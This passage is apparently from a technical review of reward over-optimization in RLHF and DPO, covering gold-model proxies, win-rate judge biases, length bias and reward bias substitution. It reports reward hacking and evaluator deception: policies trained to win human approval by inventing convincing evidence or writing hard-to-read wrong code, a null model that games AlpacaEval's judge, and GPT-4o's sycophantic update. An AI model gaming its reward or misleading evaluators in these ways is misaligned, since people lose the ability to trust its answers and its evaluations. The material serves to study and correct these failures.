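Reward model 1 is perfectly accurate but hardly distinguishes A from B, the only two responses that the strong policy normally writes. For this policy, the bound on training time is about six times longer with reward model 1 than with reward model 2. For the weak policy, reward model 1 has the higher variance, because the policy often writes C. The best reward model can therefore depend on the policy, and a benchmark that leaves out the policy can't show which reward model to use.

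Razin and colleagues normalized the scores in their experiments because multiplying every score by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding information. With models of up to eight billion parameters, they found that reward variance and accuracy both affected how quickly rewards rose. In some cases, training on a proxy with higher variance worked better than training on the true reward. Their theory is about the speed of training, and a reward model with high variance and poor accuracy may simply lead the policy to bad answers faster.

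*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) directly compared the accuracy of creative-writing judges with the quality of the policies trained on their verdicts. The judges were language models that read two stories and named the better one. Thinking judges were trained with GRPO and wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, while answer-only judges were trained with supervised fine-tuning and gave just the verdict. Each judge was then used to train policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to label. A 32-billion-parameter gold model compared the resulting stories, and its verdicts were used to calculate each policy's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses as in chess.

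The thinking judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of human-written stories, but policies trained with the answer-only judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy had four billion parameters each, the policy's rating peaked at 961 with the answer-only judge and 803 with the thinking judge. With the thinking judge, the rating then fell to 501 by step 460, below the 542 reached by a policy whose thinking judge had received no special training. Some earlier checkpoints of the thinking judge also produced better policies than later, more accurate ones.

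These results show that accuracy on fixed pairs can rank judges in the wrong order. They don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was an answer-only judge from the same Qwen3 family, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the smaller answer-only judges. A limited follow-up with a different judge model was inconclusive.

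Accuracy can also be a poor guide in DPO, where Rafailov and colleagues found no discernible relationship between implicit-reward accuracy and win rate among models of the same size. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss withstand optimization about equally well, regardless of their size and training data. Their reward models all came from one model family and used one source of labels, which may be why validation loss was more informative there. A developer choosing between quite different reward models should do a short training run with each and compare the policies' answers.

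### How far a gold model can stand for people

A gold model makes it easy to measure a whole curve, but it is a reward model with errors of its own. Gao and colleagues print the responses that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the choice was "A sponge", the usual answer, with a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which had a higher proxy score but a gold reward of −0.34. With 30,000, it was a confused answer about a pothole, whose gold reward of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. One riddle proves little about averages, but it shows that a worse answer can get a higher gold reward.

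A fall in gold reward is easier to interpret than a rise. The proxy learned from the gold model's labels, so if the gold reward falls while the proxy score rises, the policy has found responses on which the two models disagree. If both scores rise, the responses may be better, or the two models may share an error. Shared errors are plausible in the experiments by Gao and colleagues because the proxy and gold models both used the GPT-3 architecture. If the models did share errors, people might have become dissatisfied with the responses at a smaller KL divergence than the gold curve suggests.

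The labels are also less noisy than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the response with the higher gold reward as preferred, whereas human labelers often disagree. Aouad and colleagues did add random errors, and the growth with $M$ was still slow. But random errors, unlike a bias that all the labelers share, tend to average out over many comparisons.

A gold model that agrees with people about human-written text may not agree with them about a trained policy's output. The gold model that Raychev and colleagues used matched 79% of the preferences implied by Reddit votes on human-written stories. They don't claim that it agrees with readers about the stories that the policies generated after training, and they didn't ask any readers about those stories. Gold models are useful for comparing reward models and for learning the general shape of the curve. To decide where a particular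 run should stop, a developer still needs people to rate samples from several of its checkpoints.

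## Win rates and approval from model judges and people

Gold models help researchers study how proxies fail, but developers usually measure a win rate to find out whether a training run has worked. A win rate is closer to output quality than a loss or a margin, but it is still a proxy because it depends on the developer's choice of prompts and opponent, and on the judge's mistakes.

### How developers compute a win rate

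The developer computes the win rate by averaging the judge's verdicts over all prompts, counting a tie as half a win. The win rate can depend on which answer the judge reads first. Suppose that out of 100 prompts, a judge prefers the policy's answer on 40 and the opponent's on 30 in either order, and picks whichever answer comes second on the other 30. The win rate is 70% if the policy's answer always comes second and 40% if it always comes first. Judging every pair in both orders, and counting a split verdict as half a win, gives 55%.

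A win rate covers text that isn't in any preference dataset, because the policy writes the answers. Updates A and B in the earlier DPO example had the same margin and the same loss. Suppose the opponent always gives the rejected response, and the judge ranks that response below the chosen one and above all others. The win rate is 25% before training, 2% after update A and 60% after update B. Calculating a win rate requires only the text of the answers, so a developer can compare models that use different tokenizers or don't reveal their probabilities.

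In their argument for win rate, Zhang and Ranganath take the judge's preferences as given and let the developer choose the prompts and the opponent.

### The opponent and the prompts

Two policies can swap places when the opponent changes, even if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose half the prompts are about coding and half about writing, and each model's answers have a fixed quality for each kind of prompt:

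| Model | Coding quality | Writing quality | Win rate against strong opponent | Win rate against weak opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy P | 8 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| Policy Q | 6 | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Strong opponent | 7 | 7 | | |
| Weak opponent | 5 | 5 | | |

P looks better against the strong opponent and Q looks better against the weak one. If they compete directly, each wins half the time, but that depends on the mix of prompts. If 70% of the prompts were about coding, P would win 70% of the time.

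Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how much the choice of opponent affects rankings. They ranked 20 models 20 times, using a different one of them as the opponent each time and GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Only 20% of the models held the same position in every ranking. Xu and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent preferences, including cases where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In four groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of prompts, and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%.

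These inconsistencies mostly averaged out. When Xu and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and averaged over all prompts, no three models formed a cycle, though smaller discrepancies remained. GPT-4-Turbo's own answers had a win rate of 50% against GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o's had a win rate of 68% against Claude 3 Opus's. The Bradley-Terry model would therefore predict 68% for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the measured rate was 72%. Both judges are now old. Even with a perfectly consistent judge, rankings can change with the opponent, as the example of P and Q shows.

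Win rates rank models more accurately against some opponents than others. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compared every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of the Arena-Hard-v2.0 benchmark, then tested how well comparing each model with a single opponent recovered the full ranking. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, about 5 of the 231 pairs came out in the wrong order when the opponent was Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, and about 21 did when it was o3, the strongest model.

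o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts gave no information about which of the others was better. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the ranking produced with each opponent to one from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. With o3 as the opponent, about 66% of pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking. With the best opponent, Qwen3 32B, the figure was still only 79%.

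In post-training, win rates are often measured against the starting model. A successful policy may soon beat that model on nearly every prompt, and the win rate then can't distinguish later checkpoints. Comparing those checkpoints directly makes more sense. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison whenever there are three or fewer models.

### Biases of model judges

A judge's mistakes do limited damage if they are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. If the judge is right with probability $a$ and the true win rate is $w$, the measured win rate is:

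$$aw + (1-a)(1-w)$$

With a judge that is right 85% of the time, true win rates of 60% and 70% become measured win rates of 57% and 64%. The gap shrinks, but the better policy still has the higher measured win rate.

Mistakes that favour a particular habit are more serious, because a policy can learn the habit. Suppose that on 30% of prompts a judge can't tell which answer is better and picks the more confident one. On the rest, the policy and its opponent each win half the time. If training only makes the policy sound more confident than its opponent, its win rate rises from 50% to 65%.

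The best-documented bias of model judges is favouring an answer because of its position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with verdicts from human experts. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the share of wins for one position was from 50%. This gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer judges were not always less biased. The gap was 8.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 4.5 for the much older GPT-4o.

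Running the same judge again doesn't reveal position bias. When Norman and colleagues repeated the test, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each gave nearly the same verdicts as before, yet they had the two largest position biases.

Position bias also varies with the task. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a slightly smaller bias than GPT-4o-mini. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested judges on summaries of news articles, the order of the summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs and GPT-4o-mini's on 329. In 87% of those 908 pairs, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second. A developer therefore needs to measure the bias on the prompts the evaluation will use.

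A judge can have an average position bias near zero and still give many unstable verdicts, because it may favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts were inconsistent when the order of the answers was swapped in 25% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for Qwen3-4B and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

A model judge's verdict is little better than a guess if it changes when the two answers are shown in the opposite order. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges compared answers to questions from JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. They chose the correct answer in 60% to 69% of pairs where the order made no difference, but in only 47% to 51% of pairs where it did. Counting order-dependent verdicts as ties therefore loses very little information.

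Presentation order matters less when one model is clearly better. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model ten times in each order with two judges, and the same model won every time. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run are usually much closer in quality, so developers should judge them in both orders.

Model judges may also favour their own answers. This is hard to measure because a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore paired answers of similar quality. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and a pair qualified if the average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Yang and colleagues then measured how often each of 20 models chose its own answer, and subtracted a baseline calculated from comparisons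 between other models' answers.

Stronger models often had at least as much self-preference as weaker ones, and sometimes more. Asking judges to compare answers on separate dimensions, instead of giving an overall verdict, reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. The method relies on the two scoring models, whose scores had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When three human experts grouped 1,000 answers by quality, their groups agreed with the models on about 80% of pairs, though these were deliberately difficult cases.

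*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that a judge's response style and post-training data both influence its self-preference. If developers train a policy on answers written by the model that later judges it, the policy may learn to write like the judge, and its win rate may rise for that reason alone. Length is also a feature of style, but Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between the difference in length and the verdict in any of their 21 judges.

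### Agreement with people and with correct answers

Developers often justify a judge by its agreement with people. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Pro matched those of human experts on 84.9% of MT-Bench pairs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a kappa of 0.51, the highest of the 21 judges. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between this kappa and the raw agreement of 0.85 to chance agreement, but chance can't explain all of it. If each answer won equally often, $p_e$ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.70. The 84.9% agreement figure leaves out pairs that people considered tied, and kappa probably includes them, so part of the gap may reflect how badly judges recognise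 ties.

A judge that agrees with people's preferences may still be poor at finding errors. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but came 20th on JudgeBench, where its kappa was 0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 was near the top on both, with a kappa of 0.49 on MT-Bench and 0.88 on JudgeBench.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) showed that a model can get a very high win rate from a model judge without giving any useful answers. Its "null model" gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt and reached an 86.5% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, after the benchmark's correction for answer length. The researchers designed the answer to exploit the judge, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary training would find anything similar. Anyone who read two or three of the outputs would notice the problem immediately.

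### When the judge shares the reward's errors

A win rate is least reliable when the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model used in training. The table gives made-up numbers for three checkpoints from one run. The reward model's score is the sum of true quality, errors it shares with a related judge, and errors of its own. An unrelated judge has neither kind of error.

| Checkpoint | Quality | Shared errors | Reward model's own errors | Reward-model score | Related judge | Unrelated judge |
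|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| End | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The policy is over-optimized by the end of training, but the related judge still rates the last checkpoint highest, while the unrelated judge rates the middle one highest. In practice, an unrelated judge has errors too, but training didn't reward the policy for exploiting them.

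A judge can be related to the reward by being the model that labelled the training pairs, a newer model from the same family, or a model trained on the same human preferences.

There is little direct evidence on how much an unrelated judge helps. The closest evidence is Bai and colleagues' split-dataset experiment, described in Lambert's *Over Optimization*, but its second reward model would not have detected a bias present throughout the dataset. A judge from a different developer should share fewer errors, but most assistants are trained on human preferences at some stage and can pick up the same human biases.

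### When people approve wrong answers

Asking people to judge the answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a reward model trained on human preferences may also have learned what people overlook. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

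They trained seven-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the questions, they tried a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena and a task-specific one based on people's verdicts on similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the code passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise, because people in a pilot study usually checked programs with a few simple tests.

People then judged answers from the models before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five evaluators, hired online and experienced in reading and question answering, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Correct judgements earned a bonus.

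| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% to 48.2% | 42.9% to 58.5% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved | 46.7% to 70.2% | 41.0% to 65.1% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so nearly all the extra approval did not reflect more correct answers. The last row covers only questions and problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in difficulty don't affect it. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both models' answers and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they hadn't become careless.

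The trained question-answering model made more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the evaluators wrote.

However, the experiment had serious flaws. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published on ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward models didn't see the passage. The policy therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward could hardly favour correct answers over plausible ones.

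Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model and full passages for both the policy and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the coding model. The code also truncated about 30% of the programming problems, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect on programming.

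*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original paper's team, who said the reward model didn't see the passage because real people can't check long articles for every answer. They added that popular training software commonly cuts prompts short, and they still consider the misleading behaviour unintended. Withholding the passage is a reasonable way to simulate weak supervision, but the team's own evaluators did have it. A reward without access to the facts is also closer to a mismatched objective than to a good proxy that was optimised too far.

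The question-answering results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. The human measurements still show that approval can rise by 6 to 14 points with almost no improvement in correctness, even among motivated evaluators. In a typical preference study, nobody knows the correct answers, so the same rise in approval would look like progress.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User approval can mislead a developer, as it did when OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

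OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

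OpenAI ran its usual checks before releasing the update. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally gave good results, but none of those required for release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these concerns against the favourable results and released the update.

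By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong with the model. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B tests were a related judge in the sense above, because training had rewarded the model for answers that users rated highly and the tests then measured whether users liked the result. The expert testers judged on a different basis, and only they noticed a problem before release. This is a single case, and it can't show how much the user ratings contributed, because neither of OpenAI's accounts gives figures for the tests or isolates the effect of the new reward.

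The timing of feedback made the problem worse, because a thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer right after reading it, while the harm from constant agreement may take weeks to appear. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

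It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process and, in some cases, to let volunteers try new versions earlier. Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. That last change is probably the most useful, because it lets a few careful readers overrule a favourable average. Long-term satisfaction is harder to rely on, since people may stay satisfied with an assistant that keeps telling them they are right.

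## Response length and the removal of single biases

When developers find that a reward or a judge favours a habit such as flattery, they usually try to correct for that one habit. Researchers have studied response length more than any other bias of this kind, and their results show that a correction can pass the test designed for it and still make the answers worse.

People tend to prefer slightly longer answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this in two widely used datasets. In Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2.

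Training can also increase length easily. If a policy has a 20% chance of ending its answer after each sentence, its answers average five sentences, and lowering that chance to 10% doubles the average. But developers can't treat all extra length as an error, because longer answers sometimes contain something the reader needs.

### How much of the reward gain comes from length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023) measured how much of the reward gain in RLHF comes from length. The study used PPO to train seven-billion-parameter Llama models, which are now old, on three datasets: WebGPT, which has long answers to general questions, with human preferences; Stack, which has technical questions, with preferences based on upvotes; and RLCD, which has conversations with automatically generated preferences.

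"A Long Way to Go" groups responses by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compares the average reward in each group before and after training. Suppose short answers score 0 and long ones score 1, both before and after training. A policy that switches from short to long answers then gains a full point of reward overall, but nothing within any group. Any gain within the groups must therefore come from something other than length.

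Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores everything except the number of tokens:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The target length $L$ was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A further comparison used the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. A set of OpenAI models judged the answers against the starting model's.

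| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after ordinary PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the share was 15%. The figure for Stack may be high because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

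The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one on all three datasets. A judge's preference for long answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens and the longest-of-eight answers averaged 141, yet the policy's shorter answers won more often. Without the KL penalty, the length-only policy's win rate on WebGPT fell to 53%, although its answers grew to 167 tokens. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to write more descriptive answers to reach the target length. Some of the extra length was therefore probably useful. But a developer who saw only the 58% win rate could not have told whether the reward model had contributed anything beyond length.

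Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop answers from getting longer by strengthening the KL penalty, rescaling the reward, subtracting a penalty for length, or leaving overlong answers out of training. In every run where the reward rose, answers were still longer than the starting model's. The best result came from rescaling the reward on WebGPT, which cut the average length from 230 tokens to 128. The judge chose these shorter answers over the ordinary PPO answers 49% of the time, so the roughly 100 extra tokens had little effect on its choices.

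The bias came mainly from the reward models, whose scores correlated with length at 0.55 to 0.72. Balancing the WebGPT preference data by length lowered the correlation to −0.13, but it also reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance, so much of what the model had learned was apparently a preference for length. Another change to its training, however, lowered the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

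Newer reward models can have the opposite fault of scoring longer answers lower. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) describe such models in *Reward Bias Substitution* and attribute the fault to developers adjusting the training data for length. These models less often score a correct but wordy solution to a mathematics problem above a short wrong one.

### Length in DPO

The DPO margin also depends on length, because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens. Let $\bar{a}$ be the average, over the tokens of a response, of the log of the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability. With $T_w$ tokens in the chosen response and $T_l$ in the rejected one, the margin is:

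$$m = \beta\,(T_w\,\bar{a}_w - T_l\,\bar{a}_l)$$

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02 nats. With β at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.2, so the margin is 0.2. This lowers the loss without teaching the policy which response is better. If every token becomes less likely instead, the margin grows on pairs where the rejected response is longer.

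Length normalization replaces the sum with the average, so the margin becomes $\beta(\bar{a}_w - \bar{a}_l)$, which is zero in the example. But averaging also makes a single important token count less as the response gets longer. A change of 5 nats in one token adds 0.5 to a summed reward, whatever the response length. It adds 0.05 to the averaged reward of a 10-token answer and 0.0025 to that of a 200-token one. Developers therefore need a larger β with averages, and each token has more influence in a short answer than in a long one.

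Normalization doesn't remove a preference for length from the data either. If labelers usually chose the longer answer, the chosen responses still contain more places where the text continues instead of stopping, and training makes continuing more likely. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead changes the likelihood itself to separate wordiness from content. It reports better performance with outputs 10% to 40% shorter.

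Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on the conversations and the Reddit summaries. The trained models' answers were on average about twice as long as those in the data, although the preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. Smaller values of β gave longer answers.

Their remedy subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the penalized objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO with this reward adds one term to the loss:

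$$L = -\log\sigma\big(m + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l)\big)$$

The new term changes how much each pair influences training. With α at 0.01, a chosen response 100 tokens longer than the rejected one adds 1 to the value inside σ, which lowers the weight on that pair's gradient at the start of training from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The policy therefore learns most from pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer.

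With GPT-4 as the judge, adding the regularization term at the same β made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. But when Park and colleagues compared policies with similar average lengths, the regularized policies had win rates almost 20% higher on the conversations and almost 15% higher on the summaries than policies that stayed short because of a large β.

On the conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked at that point. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept growing. The regularized run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues think that ordinary DPO quickly exploited GPT-4's preference for long answers and then failed to learn subtler features of quality.

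They also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in implicit reward on answers that the policies generated. A developer who tested for length bias only on the preference pairs would therefore have found almost none.

Removing length bias doesn't remove over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that win rates still rose and then fell as KL divergence increased when training included a term to correct for length bias. It also found that length explained more of the implicit reward in weaker models.

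### Win rates at equal length

A judge that favours long answers can make a wordy policy look like a good one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where a model judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. In simplified form:

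$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma(q + d_x + c\,\Delta)$$

Here $q$ is a term for the model, $d_x$ a term for the instruction, $\Delta$ the difference in length and $c$ the fitted effect of length. To estimate the win rate at equal length, the method sets $\Delta$ to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions. Suppose a model has $q = 0.2$ on an instruction with $d_x = 0$, and its longer answer adds 0.8. Its predicted chance of winning is 73%, but at equal length it would be 55%.

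According to *RainbowPO*, the correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. It also made the win rate much harder to raise just by writing more.

The main objection to correcting for length is that a longer answer may win because it is better. Suppose a policy adds a 60-token warning about drug interactions wherever a patient needs one. The judge prefers these answers because of the warning, but they are also longer, so the regression can attribute part of the wins to length. The equal-length comparison is also hypothetical, since nobody has written the shorter answer, and it might have left out the warning.

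The correlation of 0.98 is good evidence that the correction helps rank many different models. It is weaker evidence about two checkpoints from one run, where one checkpoint's answers may be longer because they are more complete. People who vote in Chatbot Arena may also favour longer answers, so agreement with them doesn't prove the correction has removed the bias. Length bias may matter less with newer judges, since Norman and colleagues found almost none in theirs. A developer can report the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average length together, and read some answers when the two win rates conflict.

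### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Suppose a developer decides to penalize length and the answers do get shorter. Lamparth and colleagues looked at what else changes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback for 600 steps, using an eight-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family. The training reward was the reward model's score minus a penalty for each token:

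$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}(y)}{100}$$

They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. Besides length, they measured the confidence the model expressed in words, its accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it has to answer factual questions without a list of options. They also used AUROC to measure how well expressed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly picked right answer comes with more confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 0.5 means that confidence is uninformative.

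| | No penalty | With the length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average response length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Expressed confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they were before training, so GRPO alone doesn't explain the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have considered the penalty a success.

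Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They argue that removing one bias from a reward shifts optimization pressure onto other features correlated with that bias. They attribute the rise in confidence to the length penalty, which discourages hedging. Dropping a phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" saves several tokens and makes the answer more confident.

The experiment shows that the penalty caused the drop in accuracy, but it doesn't show that overconfidence contributed. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points. Shorter answers may give the model fewer tokens in which to work towards a fact, which would hardly matter on a multiple-choice test. Separating these explanations would require a run that shortened the answers while holding confidence constant. The result also comes from one small model and one reward model.

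### Six possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify the effect of a correction by comparing two policies trained with the same KL penalty, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They check how the true reward changes and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one changes on average. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are fixed.

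| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect on the policy's quality | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The table classifies the GRPO experiment as harmful bias substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy in place of true reward. If the shorter answers alone caused the drop in accuracy, "overcorrection" would describe the cause better, but the table sorts outcomes by what changed, not why it changed.

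The classification is also strict, because it counts a change in either direction. A length penalty that improved the answers and also made them less sycophantic would be classed as a contaminated success. Length often isn't spurious in this sense, since a longer answer can be more informative. Lamparth and colleagues accept this and treat a feature as spurious whenever a developer has chosen to remove it.

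### Why a fixed test set can't separate them

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on an audit set, a fixed collection of prompts and responses. They check that its scores no longer follow length and that it still ranks the responses well. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such a test can't distinguish a successful mitigation from a contaminated success, a bias substitution or an overcorrection. The proof gives four cases with the same audit set, reward model, correction and true reward but different starting models. Every score calculated on the audit set is identical across the four cases, but each case has a different outcome.

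As a simple example, suppose each response has a length $y_1$, a confidence $y_2$ and a quality $y_3$. True reward is $y_3$, the reward model's score is $y_1 + y_2 + y_3$, and the correction removes $y_1$. In the starting model's responses, all three features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Length has a correlation of $\rho$ with confidence and $s$ with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

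The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, from which DPO is derived, gives the result of training. For a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a reward $c \cdot y$, the best policy has the same spread as the starting model and a mean of $\Sigma c/\beta$. With β at 1, the original reward gives an average confidence of $1 + \rho$ and an average quality of $1 + s$. The corrected reward gives 1 for both. The correction therefore changes confidence by $-\rho$ and quality by $-s$:

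| Correlation of length with confidence, ρ | Correlation of length with quality, s | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Successful mitigation |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the third case, the starting model's longer answers tend to be better and less confident. Rewarding length had raised quality and held confidence down, so removing that reward lowers quality and raises confidence. Confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model gave it no weight. Describing this case as pressure moving from length to confidence is therefore misleading, because the change comes from how length and confidence were already correlated in the starting model's answers.

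The theorem covers ranking accuracy, correlation with length and any other score based on the audit set, even if the developer knows the true reward of every response in it. But it proves only that the four cases can occur, not how often a real correction goes wrong. It also assumes that training reaches the best policy under the KL penalty.

The most important assumption is that the audit set stays the same when the starting model changes. This is true of standard reward-model benchmarks, which use a fixed set of responses. If a developer audits the starting model's own responses instead, the developer can measure the correlations $\rho$ and $s$, and the proof no longer applies. The developer could then in principle predict the outcome by reweighting those responses, but the responses that a trained policy favours may be too rare in the sample for a reliable prediction.

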